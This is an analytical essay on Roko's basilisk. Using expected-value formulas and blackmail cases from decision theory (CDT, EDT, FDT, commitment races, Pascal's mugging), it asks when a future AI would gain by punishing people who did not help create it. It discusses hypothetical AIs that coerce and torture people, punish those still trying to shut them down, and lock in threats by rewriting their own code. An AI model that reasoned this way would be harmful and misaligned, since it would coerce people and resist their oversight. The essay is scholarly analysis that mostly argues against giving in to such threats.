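Let p₁ be the chance that she helps if the AI is one that follows through, and p₀ the chance that she helps if it isn't. A policy of leaving everyone alone is worth p₀ × 10 to the AI. A policy of punishing non-helpers is worth p₁ × 10 − (1 − p₁) × 1, since the AI pays 1 whenever she doesn't help. Subtracting one from the other gives the value of adopting the punishing policy:

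(p₁ − p₀) × 10 − (1 − p₁) × 1

Suppose she has a 10% chance of helping anyway, so p₀ = 0.1. If a real threat would raise this to 20%, the policy gains the AI 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 per person. Among a thousand such people, it produces 100 extra helpers, worth 1,000, and leaves 800 people to punish, which loses the AI 800. If the threat would raise the chance only to 15%, the policy loses the AI 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35 per person. Among a thousand people, it produces 50 extra helpers, worth 500, and leaves 850 to punish, which loses the AI 850. The AI breaks even when p₁, the chance of helping under the threat, is 2/11, or about 18%.

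So a threat can work on some people and still not be worth making. How well it has to work depends on what the help is worth. If one person's help were worth 0.1 instead of 10, as it might be if Charles Stross is right about how indirect most people's influence is, p₁ would have to exceed 92%. Soares and Fallenstein describe an ordinary blackmailer with a similar problem. He has a computer virus that will cost him at least $150 million if it goes off, and he hopes to extract $100 million from an AI trader by threatening to let it go off. He would therefore need to be more than 60% sure that the trader would pay before releasing the virus made sense. They suppose that he is risk-averse and can read the trader's source code, so he releases the virus only when he is quite sure the trader will pay.

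An updateless AI could be similarly selective, sparing any group for which the formula gives a negative number. It would have a reason to punish only the kind of people whose help depended closely on its policy. It would gain nothing from punishing people who would have ignored it under any policy, or who would have helped regardless.

A loss of 1 from punishing the woman might seem too high, since punishing one person could take up a negligible share of a superintelligence's resources. If the loss were 0.01, the threat that raised her chance of helping to 15% would become worthwhile, gaining the AI about 0.49. This is a good objection if the AI is indifferent to people, but it is much less convincing for the benevolent AI that Roko described, which would count the woman's suffering as a loss in itself. If the loss from punishing her were 10, even the threat that raised her chance of helping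 to 20% would leave the AI 7 worse off.

The policy makes sense only if p₁ is higher than p₀, however few resources the punishment takes. If they are equal, the AI wastes whatever resources it uses to punish people.

### An AI that people believe has no need to follow through

The woman can't see what the AI will do, so she has to act on what she believes it will do. In the same 2014 comment, Yudkowsky described a further obstacle that follows from this. An AI that hoped to influence her would do best if she believed the threat but the AI never carried it out. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, expecting cooperation in return. Here, the AI would defect by letting people believe that punishment was coming and then not punishing them. She would need very strong knowledge of the AI to rule this out.

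The formula can include her beliefs. Let t be the chance that she believes the threat when it is real, and f the chance that she believes it when it isn't. Suppose half of those who believe the threat choose to help, and nobody else does. Then p₁ is t/2 and p₀ is f/2.

| t | f | p₁ | p₀ | Value of the punishing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
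| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.5 |

In the top two rows, people are equally likely to believe a real threat, but the results differ because they are not equally good at dismissing a false one. When t and f are equal, punishing only lowers the AI's payoff. The bottom row is the most surprising, because everyone who considers the AI is certain that it will punish them, yet it has no reason to do so. Half of them help, which gives the AI an average of 5 per person. They would be just as afraid whatever the AI was really like, so it keeps all of that if it doesn't punish those who don't help.

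The policy also isn't worthwhile if people are hard to convince. If t is below 2/11, again about 18%, the AI loses by punishing people even if nobody ever believes a false threat. For the policy to be worthwhile, people must believe the threat fairly often when it is real and noticeably less often when it isn't.

Yudkowsky thought that two AIs with detailed knowledge of each other and a strong wish to cooperate might manage to rely on each other in this way, but he didn't think a human could. He also wrote that he was leaving out other obstacles, in case the logic he had described was flawed. Readers therefore can't assess his full case, but the obstacle he did describe doesn't depend on the others.

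### What would a person have to know?

Most of what leads people to believe in the threat is unconnected to what any future AI will do. Someone who reads a retelling of Roko's post and lies awake over it would have done the same if the AI were going to be harmless, so for her t equals f. If the AI does punish people, she will have been right by coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two pink calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. Choosing a different colour for the one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

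A person who had the AI's source code and could work out what it did would be in a much better position, and so might the people who build it. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who know an agent well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. If they could also predict its threats this well, t would be 0.9 and f would be 0.1, and the punishing policy would be worth 3.45, far more than in any row of the table. But people who know that much about an AI before anyone has switched it on can usually change it, so if they found that it would torture them for not helping, they could fix the code.

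Someone without access to the AI's code might try to predict its decision through philosophy. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species could independently arrive at the same correct decision theory, much as they could both discover arithmetic. Suppose that all sufficiently capable AIs arrive at one theory and that this theory settles whether to punish people who didn't help. A person who reasoned carefully enough would then work out the same answer as the AI, so her belief would depend on the AI's actual decision after all.

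This is the most plausible way to make t larger than f, and with the numbers used here, her reasoning wouldn't have to be very reliable. The policy would benefit the AI if she were right just over 57% of the time, both when the threat was real and when it wasn't. If her help were worth only 2 to the AI, she would have to be right more than 80% of the time, and if it were worth 1, the AI would only break even with perfect accuracy.

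Probably no one could reach even 57%. Decision theorists have worked on these problems for decades and still disagree about the right theory. Even if she knew the right theory, she would have to work out the AI's goals, what it would give up by punishing, and how people like her respond to threats. Whether the policy benefits the AI depends on all of these, and her own reasoning is part of what determines the answer.

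A good record of correct beliefs also doesn't by itself give an AI a reason to punish someone. If AIs that punish are rare, a person who dismisses every such threat might be right nearly all the time. But she would dismiss a real threat too, so t and f are both 0 for her, and no AI gains anything by punishing her.

The calculation is less reassuring if punishing people has very little downside for the AI. With a downside of 0.01 and t at 0.6, the policy is worthwhile as soon as f is about 0.0014 lower than t. A vague sense of what sort of AI people are likely to build might make that much difference, but nobody could tell whether such faint evidence put t above or below f. Developers who meant to build a vindictive AI might hide the fact, for example, which would make people less likely to believe in the threat when it was real. An AI trying to decide whether its policy had been worthwhile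 would have to settle this question about people who lived long before it.

Thinking harder about the AI could help it only by widening the gap between t and f. Dwelling on how terrible the punishment would be raises both about equally. In his angry 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky warned people not to think about superintelligences considering blackmail in enough detail to give them a motive to follow through. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail. In terms of the formula, his warning applies only if the person would have reached a different conclusion had the AI been different. Yudkowsky also asked why anyone would go to so much trouble to give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats. Whether someone who had given it that reason should give in is a separate question.

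### Punishing people to build a reputation

An AI that still needs supporters has a causal reason to reward past ones, and it might have a similar reason to punish people who failed to help. Other powerful agents who see it punish someone may become more willing to do what it wants, and even an AI that follows CDT can take that into account. If the change in those agents' behaviour is worth more than 1 to the AI, it should punish her.

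This reply is sound but incomplete, because an unannounced threat is a poor way to build a reputation. The AI can show that it carries out its threats only to people who know it made one, and the woman received no message. Onlookers would see a powerful machine hurting someone for what she failed to do before it existed, and some might conclude that it was vindictive and that they should unite against it. An AI that wanted to look reliable could openly demand something of a living person and punish a refusal. Everyone would understand more clearly what had happened, and the person might comply, which someone whose chance to help has passed cannot do.

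An AI could also build a reputation without punishing everyone who didn't help. In the group of a thousand people where 200 help, 800 don't. If publicly punishing eight of them impressed the audience as much as punishing all 800, the other 792 punishments would add nothing. An AI with this motive would choose cases that an audience would notice and understand. Someone who once read about a thought experiment and did nothing is not an obvious choice.

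The AI could have a causal reason to act against people who are still trying to shut it down, regardless of whether they foresaw it or helped to build it. That reason would apply equally to a former donor who was now trying to shut it down, but not to a non-helper who had since lost interest.

A threat based on reputation would be easier to predict than an acausal one. The anticipator would need to judge whether the AI would still have rivals or need supporters once it existed, and whether they would care how it had treated people like her, but she wouldn't need to know its source code or decision theory. People can at least gather evidence about such questions of power and politics. The more completely the AI takes control, the fewer agents it has left to impress, so the all-powerful AI of the popular retellings has the least use for a reputation.

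## Should a person who expects such a threat give in?

Suppose the anticipator thinks, despite these obstacles, that there is a real chance the AI will punish her if she doesn't help. In the example with four numbers, helping lowers her payoff by 1 and punishment lowers it by 100. If she assumes that her choice has no effect on the AI's policy, she should help whenever she puts the chance of punishment above 1%.

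An AI has a motive to punish non-helpers only if the prospect of punishment makes enough people help. If people facing such a threat never gave in, the motive would disappear. Whether that gives one person a good reason to refuse depends on her decision theory. Decision theorists have analyzed the choice between giving in and refusing in blackmail cases with exact payoffs.

### Mechanical blackmail

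Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer who holds information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish the information, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the victim can stop it, by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. Because she doesn't want to expose herself, she runs it only if she predicts that he will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The victim has now received her blackmail letter.

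He pays under CDT because the program is already running and $1,000 is far less than $1,000,000. He also pays under EDT, since refusing would be evidence that he is about to lose the million. The blackmailer can foresee both decisions and expect followers of either theory to pay. Before the letter came, those followers would have paid for a binding commitment to refuse.

A follower of FDT refuses to pay, because he considers what would happen if his decision procedure yielded each answer. If it yields "pay", the blackmailer, whose predictions are never wrong, foresees this, runs the program and gets her $1,000. If it yields "refuse", she foresees that too and doesn't run the program, so he receives no letter and loses nothing.

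The same reasoning holds if the blackmailer makes a small rate of errors. If he wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, a refuser loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while a payer always gets a letter and loses $1,000. A follower of FDT therefore refuses even after getting the letter, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will lose him the million. Above an error rate of 0.1%, refusing loses more on average than paying, so a follower of FDT gives in. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which he would pay, but this must be a slip, since refusing would then lose him only $110 on average.

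### Retro blackmail

Someone who expects blackmail might try to protect himself by committing to refuse. In the case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a follower of CDT turns down a free chance to do this. It involves the AI trader and the blackmailer with the computer virus, who is a researcher. Once he releases the virus, each of them loses $150 million unless the trader pays him $100 million. Events now happen in this order:

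1. The researcher obtains the trader's original source code.
2. The trader, which knows this, has an opportunity to rewrite itself so that it will never pay.
3. The researcher works out from the old code what the trader will have done with that opportunity, and decides whether to release the virus.
4. If he releases it, the trader either pays or lets it go off.

A trader that follows CDT leaves its code alone at step 2. It reasons that the researcher is studying an old copy, and that nothing it does now can change what he finds. If he is going to release the virus anyway, a trader that can still pay loses $100 million and one that can't loses $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that a trader certain the virus will be released would even spend $49 million to avoid rewriting its code. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

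Under FDT, the trader treats its choice at step 2 as the output of the procedure that the researcher is studying. If it rewrites itself, the old code already shows that it would, so he never releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein don't work the case through for EDT, but what the trader does seems to depend on timing. While it doesn't know what the researcher will do, it rewrites itself, because doing so would be evidence that he predicts a refusal. If it has missed that chance and the virus is already out, it pays.

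An anticipator is in the trader's position if the AI judges her from old records. Suppose she resolves at forty never to give in, but the AI predicts her behaviour from letters she wrote at twenty. Under CDT, her resolution doesn't protect her, because it can't change the letters. It helps only if the letters already show that she was the kind of person who would make it.

### XOR blackmail

Refusal is also the right answer in some cases where nobody makes a threat, and EDT goes wrong there. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a woman who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He also predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a letter that explains what he is doing. He sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true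 (logicians abbreviate "exactly one of two" as XOR):

- The house has no termites, and she will pay.
- The house has termites, and she will not pay.

When the letter arrives, she pays under EDT, because she can be sure that there are no termites if she pays and that there are if she refuses. Under CDT she refuses, because sending money has no effect on termites. She also refuses under FDT, because her decision procedure influences whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites.

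Suppose 1,000 homeowners have heard such rumours, and 100 of them have termites regardless of whether they would pay. If all 1,000 would pay, the predictor writes to the 900 without termites and collects $900,000. If all would refuse, he writes to the 100 with termites and collects nothing.

EDT could lead an anticipator into a similar mistake. Suppose cautious societies tend to produce both many people who help and AIs that leave everyone alone. Her decision to help would then be evidence that the AI would leave her alone, even if it didn't affect what the AI did. A follower of EDT might help for that reason.

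This table gives the choice in each case once the letter has come or the virus is out.

| | Mechanical blackmail | Retro blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from paying | $1,000 | $100 million | $1,000 |
| Loss from refusing | $1,000,000 | $150 million | Nothing beyond any termite damage |
| CDT | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| EDT | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| FDT | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

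### Refusing as a policy

If an AI threatens only people it expects to give in, it won't threaten someone known to refuse. She doesn't help the AI, and both get 0. Someone known to give in loses 1 to every AI that threatens her.

Some AIs might punish a person for refusing even if they had predicted that she would refuse. Let u be the share of such AIs among all those that would threaten someone who would give in. For each threatener, she loses 1 by giving in and 100u on average by refusing, so refusing is better only if u is below 1%. Mistaken predictions make refusing worse. Suppose u is 0.6%, and 0.5% of the time the other threateners mistake a refuser for someone who would give in. Refusing then loses her about 1.1 on average, so she should give in, although she should still refuse if she faced only one of these two risks.

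The limit of 1% is the loss from giving in divided by the loss from being punished. The same ratio is 0.1% in mechanical blackmail and two thirds for the researcher's virus. The policy of refusing is therefore least robust against the most severe punishments, the kind described in retellings of Roko's argument.

The share u should not include any AI that adopts a threat only if it finds the threat worthwhile, since such an AI gains nothing by punishing someone who would refuse under any policy. Refusing is a good response to an AI that calculates in this way and predicts her well, but not to one that punishes out of malice or because its makers built it to punish. If everybody refused, the calculating AIs would stop making threats, and only AIs that refusal doesn't deter would still make them.

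The calculation favours giving in too much in one respect, because it counts her loss from helping only when there is a threatener. A victim of mechanical blackmail pays after a letter arrives, but an anticipator gets no letter and must decide whether to help without knowing whether any threatener will ever exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI will be a threatener, and u is 5%. She loses 1 for certain if she helps and 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 on average if she refuses, so refusing is better even though u is well above 1%.

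EDT is also closer to FDT when no letter has arrived. A blackmail victim who follows EDT pays because he already knows that the blackmailer has acted. An anticipator has no such knowledge, so she is more like the person facing the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Her refusal is some evidence that people who think as she does also refuse, and therefore that an AI would gain little by threatening them.

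### One refuser among many

An AI might set a single policy for a large group instead of judging each person separately. Take the thousand people of whom 100 would help anyway and another 100 would help under a threat. The punishing policy gains the AI 200. Each person who switches from giving in to refusing reduces that gain by 11, because the AI loses her help, worth 10, and loses another 1 by punishing her. The policy still gains the AI 2 after 18 people have switched, but it becomes a loss if a nineteenth does.

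A lone refuser in this group is worse off than if she had given in, because the AI still carries out its policy and punishes her along with everyone else who didn't help. Her refusal protects her only if the AI can tell her apart from the people who give in, or if at least eighteen of them refuse as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar problem in which an agent can spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and will receive $1,000,000 only if she and nine others all vote. If ten followers of CDT know that they all follow it, none of them votes unless she already expects the others to. Ten followers of FDT vote, because each sees that the others are reasoning as she is. Nineteen followers of FDT could refuse the AI's threat on the same grounds. But people who have heard of the basilisk don't all reason alike, and many have never considered decision theory, so an anticipator can't assume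 that eighteen others will decide as she does.

A follower of CDT has a simpler reason to refuse. She acts before the AI does, so the records it later reads will include her refusal, which may help convince it that threats don't work on people like her. One person's record probably wouldn't make much difference, and an updateless AI might disregard it when choosing its policy, as it disregards other observations.

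### Is it irrational to refuse?

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to refuse to pay in the blackmail cases. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a man who can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret something that would ruin him. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the man is certain he will never be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks he would be insane not to pay. People who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but that doesn't help a man who is already being blackmailed. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

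The LessWrong commenter dxu replied that the man shouldn't assume he is the real victim. A good predictor has to consider what he would do on receiving the letter, so his reasoning also takes place, in some form, in the prediction. If he is only the predicted version, refusing prevents the blackmail. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he chooses could make him hypothetical. dxu's point is much stronger if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation, as in Neal's discussion of Newcomb's problem, than if she has only formed an opinion of the man's character.

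Schwarz's objection is weaker when applied to someone who only anticipates a threat. He says that the man who received the blackmail letter can no longer avoid being blackmailed, but an anticipator has received no letter and doesn't know whether any AI will ever threaten her. She can refuse to give in without accepting the strange conclusion that people should ignore threats they have already received.

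Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory, FDT, by claiming that its followers do at least as well as others in every "fair" problem, meaning one in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who have just received a blackmail letter, followers of CDT do far better, because they pay $1 and escape ruin. Followers of FDT do better only if one also counts how rarely they get letters. He sees no neutral reason to prefer that measure, and he thinks the definition of fairness favours FDT too much. A defender of CDT could say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

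Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they can't define fairness precisely. They imagine someone who keeps a copy of an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while followers of other theories may escape punishment. This seems unfair to the FDT agent, but nobody has a general method for turning the scenario into an equivalent test for a follower of causal decision theory (CDT).

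Schwarz also offers a case in which he thinks FDT makes its followers worse off. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he has the child and is miserable, while a follower of CDT in his position has a much better life. A commenter, artifax, replied that if every generation reasons identically, the story needs an endless line of ancestors and becomes inconsistent. If father and son are only likely to reason alike, artifax argued, FDT still makes the son more likely to exist. Schwarz could see no statistical sense in which FDT does better in that version. The case is awkward for FDT because the man gives up his happiness to secure his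 existence, even though he already exists.

### Pride as an alternative

People could resist blackmail without a new decision theory. Schwarz suggests building an agent that follows CDT but is so vengeful that it would rather see both sides ruined than submit. A blackmailer who knows this leaves the agent alone, just as she would leave a follower of FDT alone.

This works well when the stakes are modest, but the pride has to be as large as the threat. In the example with four numbers, an anticipator who is certain of punishment will refuse only if giving in would hurt her pride by more than 99. In mechanical blackmail, the victim would have to value his pride at more than $999,000. Few people are proud enough to accept a lifetime of torture rather than make a donation. But an anticipator who puts the chance of punishment at 2% will refuse if giving in would hurt her pride by just over 1,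 and many people probably have that much pride.

### Which predictions depend on her?

FDT relies on a distinction between things that depend on an agent's decision procedure and things that merely correlate with it. William MacAskill, the philosopher who devised the Bomb case, criticized this distinction in a 2019 LessWrong post. A predictor might fully simulate a person's reasoning, or might only have noticed that people of her nationality usually take one box. Under FDT, she should take one box in the first case but perhaps two in the second, even if both predictors are equally accurate. MacAskill found it implausible that the right choice should depend so much on how the predictor works, especially since many methods fall between these two.

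Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by holding that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, so a method between the extremes can produce partial dependence. This avoids a sudden jump from full dependence to none, but it doesn't establish how strong the dependence is in a given case.

MacAskill also doubted whether there is always a fact about which procedure a physical thing is carrying out. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might be making mistakes, or the sign might have the opposite meaning there. If nothing about the calculator itself settles this, nothing settles whether it runs the same procedure as ours. Soares and Levinstein accept that FDT needs an account of when two procedures are similar, and that nobody has a full one. They think the answer is clear in the cases they discuss, but it is unclear in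 the case of an AI consulting fragmentary records of a person.

A related difficulty is that FDT requires an agent to suppose impossible things. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement. If an agent's procedure yields "refuse", then supposing that it yields "pay" would let her derive that the blackmailer writes to her, that he doesn't, and that her box contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions about her predictors. But mathematicians can do this because they don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent who has worked out what her procedure yields has to suppose something she knows to be false.

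Schwarz suggests avoiding the problem by supposing only that one is the kind of agent who pays. Such agents could exist, so this supposes nothing impossible. It would be enough for most of the case for refusal, since a blackmailer cares whether her victim is the kind who pays, not what some mathematical function outputs.

MacDermott and colleagues raised the practical problem of how a follower of FDT could find out what she needs to know. People can often learn by experiment what an act would cause, but nobody can run an experiment in which a fixed procedure yields a different result everywhere at once. Academic philosophers have nonetheless taken the theory seriously. Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that then rejected it, but the *Journal of Philosophy* published a version of Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* in May 2020.

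### Racing to commit

If refusing works because an AI can foresee it, an AI might copy the tactic by committing itself to punish refusal before considering whether people will refuse. It would then be among the AIs counted in u, and anyone who knew about it would have a reason to give in.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what happens when both sides think this way. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters more. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw the steering wheel out the window wins, but if both do, they crash.

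Kokotajlo stresses that an agent moves "first" if it makes its commitment before learning about the other's, even if it acts later in time. An anticipator lives before the AI, but she moves second if she works out that it will punish refusal and then decides what to do. To move first, she has to decide to refuse without investigating its policy. An AI also moves first if it commits to punishing refusers without investigating her. If both commit in this way, she gets −100 and the AI gets −1.

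His main example involves two AIs that each resolve to punish bullying but disagree about what bullying is. One defines it as demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 10 units, and the first AI has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 3.33 and the second 6.67, which is two thirds of the maximum for each. If the first insists on 5 and the second on 6.67, their demands exceed the 10 units available, and they go to war.

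Kokotajlo argues that AIs may not be clever enough to avoid this when they commit, because the race pushes them to commit early, while they still know little. Threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people today, but he points out that an AI could bind itself by altering its own code, which people can't do, and that others might find it harder to retaliate. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. When he first learned about updateless decisions, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad he couldn't bind himself to it.

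Commitments can also prevent conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between powerful AIs, notes that an AI could promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other side has made the same promise. It also warns that credible commitments could lock in incompatible demands. Such conditional promises only work if each side can check the other's commitment, and a person anticipating an AI that doesn't exist yet can't prove a commitment to it or get proof from it.

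### Yudkowsky's answer from the ultimatum game

In reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky doubted that capable agents would let whoever committed first take nearly everything. His answer uses the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. An agent that cares only about the money on offer accepts $1, so a proposer can keep $9 by committing to that split.

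Yudkowsky's alternative is to accept unfair proposals only some of the time. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. She accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so his expected payoff is just under 5/6 × $6 = $5, less than he would get from a fair proposal. If he demands $9, she accepts with a probability just under 5/9. This policy means the proposer never gains by demanding too much, but a small disagreement about fairness doesn't make conflict certain. In the quarrel over 10 units, the first AI could agree to the second's demand for 6.67 just under 75% of the time.

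Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AIs, objected in 2023 that a strategy can be the best one in advance and still end in conflict. When the proposer demands $6, the responder will refuse about one time in six, and both players will then get nothing. The proposer might also have good reasons to insist on more than a fair share. Suppose he believes that 90% of the agents he could meet will give him 6.67 units, and that the rest will fight and leave him with nothing. Demanding 6.67 gets him 6 on average, which is better than a fair 5, so he accepts a 10% chance of a fight. Yudkowsky's method deters him only if enough of the agents he meets use it and he knows that they do.

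The method gives an anticipator no extra help with a threat. In an ultimatum game both players gain from agreement, but the anticipator gains nothing from the AI that she wouldn't have had without the threat. She could still give in some of the time. If she would never help without a threat, a punishing policy benefits the AI only if she would give in to a threat more than 1 time in 11. She could give in slightly less often than that, and a calculating AI wouldn't threaten her. But her expected loss would then be an average of what she loses by helping and what she loses by refusing, so either always helping or always refusing would be at least as good.

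### What nobody has proved

Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no fair problem in which a rival theory does systematically better than FDT. This is not a proof that none exists, and the claim cannot be made exact enough to prove until there is a precise definition of fairness and a theory of impossible suppositions. There is also no general result that followers of FDT or UDT never give in to blackmail. They give in to mechanical blackmail once the blackmailer errs too often, and they give in in the example with four numbers once u is high enough. A rule of ignoring all threats would also require both sides to share a definition of a threat. Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because they don't share a definition of bullying.

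The published blackmail cases also simplify the threatener. The victim chooses a policy of refusing, and the threatener only predicts that policy and adjusts to it. An AI that chose policies as the victim does could instead hold its own policy fixed and expect people to adjust.

In the example with four numbers, the anticipator might always refuse and the AI never punish, so both get 0. Or the AI might always punish refusal and she might help because of it, so she gets −1 and the AI gets 10. In either case, neither would gain by changing policy alone. Nobody has shown that agents who reason well must end up in the first outcome, but it is far easier for a human to reach, because she can refuse without knowing anything about the AI, whereas the second requires her to have predicted what it will do.

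## Does a small chance of a terrible punishment settle the matter?

Someone who accepts every objection so far might still feel uneasy. She thinks the AI will almost certainly never exist, or never care what she did, but that still leaves some chance of a dreadful punishment. Suppose the punishment is H times as bad as what she loses by helping. If her choice doesn't affect whether the AI punishes people who didn't help, she should help whenever the chance of being punished for not helping is above 1/H. That threshold is 1% when H is 100, as in the example with four numbers, and one in a million when H is a million.

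*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post that defends the threat, relies on this reasoning. It imagines someone who gave the AI a 0.1% chance of existing, behaved as though it never would, and is now being tortured. She would probably think that she had never fully understood the risk. But someone being tortured by a different AI for helping the first one would think so too. People usually regret a bet they lost, and their regret doesn't show that the bet was a bad one.

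### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because it was the best bet, whether or not anyone could prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out his main argument in a table like this one, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
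| She wagers for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| She wagers against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is the chance that God exists, wagering for God has an expected value of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁. This is infinite for any p above zero, however small, while the expected value of wagering against God is finite.

Infinity also causes trouble for the argument. The philosophers Duff and Hájek pointed out that someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads also has an infinite expectation, because half of infinity is still infinity. So does someone who ignores Pascal, since she might end up believing in God anyway. The same problem arises in a version of the basilisk where the punishment is infinitely bad. Someone who tries to help might not help enough, and any chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so helping is as bad as refusing. Some philosophers would break such ties by comparing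 the probabilities, but the argument about AI needs only a very large finite punishment.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a finite version. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. The number has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe, but a few symbols can define it. One common rule favours simple explanations by giving a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Under that rule, the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

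The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver.

| | The mugger delivers | The mugger does not deliver |
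|---|---|---|
| Pascal hands over the wallet | 1,000 quadrillion − 1 | −1 |
| Pascal keeps the wallet | 0 | 0 |

On average, handing over the wallet gains Pascal 100 − 1 = 99 happy days, so he hands it over.

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal gives the mugger 1 chance in 1,000 of returning ten times the wallet's value, but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times its value. This protects him until he agrees to name one probability that the mugger will keep any promise, however extravagant. From then on, the mugger can win by promising more. Someone retelling the basilisk can do the same by making the torture last longer when a listener puts the chance of punishment at one in a billion.

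### Where the AI threat differs

Pascal insisted that everyone has to wager. In most versions of the basilisk, the AI threatens only people who foresaw it, so someone who has never thought about it has no bet to make. A person who accepts the basilisk argument would therefore expose her friends to a new danger by telling them about it, whereas a person who accepts Pascal's argument does her friends a favour by passing it on. The exemption for people who never foresaw the AI doesn't help anyone who already knows the argument, since they can't choose to forget it.

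Hearing the basilisk argument also gives her almost no evidence that the AI will exist, because the AI didn't send it to anyone, and people would have passed it on whether or not such an AI was ever going to exist. Bostrom's mugger, by contrast, claims to have magic powers himself, so he has a point when he says that his claim must count at least a little in favour of his having them.

The other important difference is that helping the AI might well bring it into existence, whereas paying the mugger doesn't give him magic powers and wagering for God doesn't create God.

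### AIs that punish helpers

Pascal's table includes only his own God. Diderot objected in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". Philosophers call this the *many-gods objection*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a later version by James Cargile, who imagined, for every real number x, a different God who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky made the same point about AI in the 2010 discussion of Roko's post, noting that one could just as reasonably postulate an opposing AI.

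To include such an AI in the sum, let a be the chance of an AI that punishes people who don't help, and b the chance of one that punishes people who do. Suppose both punishments are equally bad and at most one of these AIs will exist.

| | An AI punishes non-helpers (chance a) | An AI punishes helpers (chance b) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| She helps | −1 | −101 | −1 |
| She does not help | −100 | 0 | 0 |

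On average, she loses 1 + 100b by helping and 100a by not helping. Helping is therefore better only if

(a − b) × 100 > 1

Suppose a is 0.02. If b is 0.005, her expected loss is 1.5 if she helps and 2 if she doesn't, so she should help. If b is 0.015, her expected loss from helping rises to 2.5, so she shouldn't. The two options are equally good when b is 0.01, so the argument for helping fails if the opposite AI is even slightly more than half as likely as the first. If she ignored the probabilities and minimized her worst possible loss, she would also refuse, because she could lose 101 by helping but at most 100 by refusing.

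The chance *a* should cover only AIs that would punish *her*. If she has a policy of refusing threats, *a* therefore excludes any AI that this policy would deter.

It isn't hard to think of AIs that would punish helpers:

- An AI that cares about safety might punish people who supported reckless development, so that anyone who foresaw this would be more careful.
- A rival might punish people who helped the first AI, to make them less willing to help it.
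- An AI might resent its own existence. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a supercomputer called AM blames humanity for its tortured existence, kills everyone except five people and torments those five forever. RationalWiki comments that anyone who expected an AI like AM would do better to try to stop AI development.
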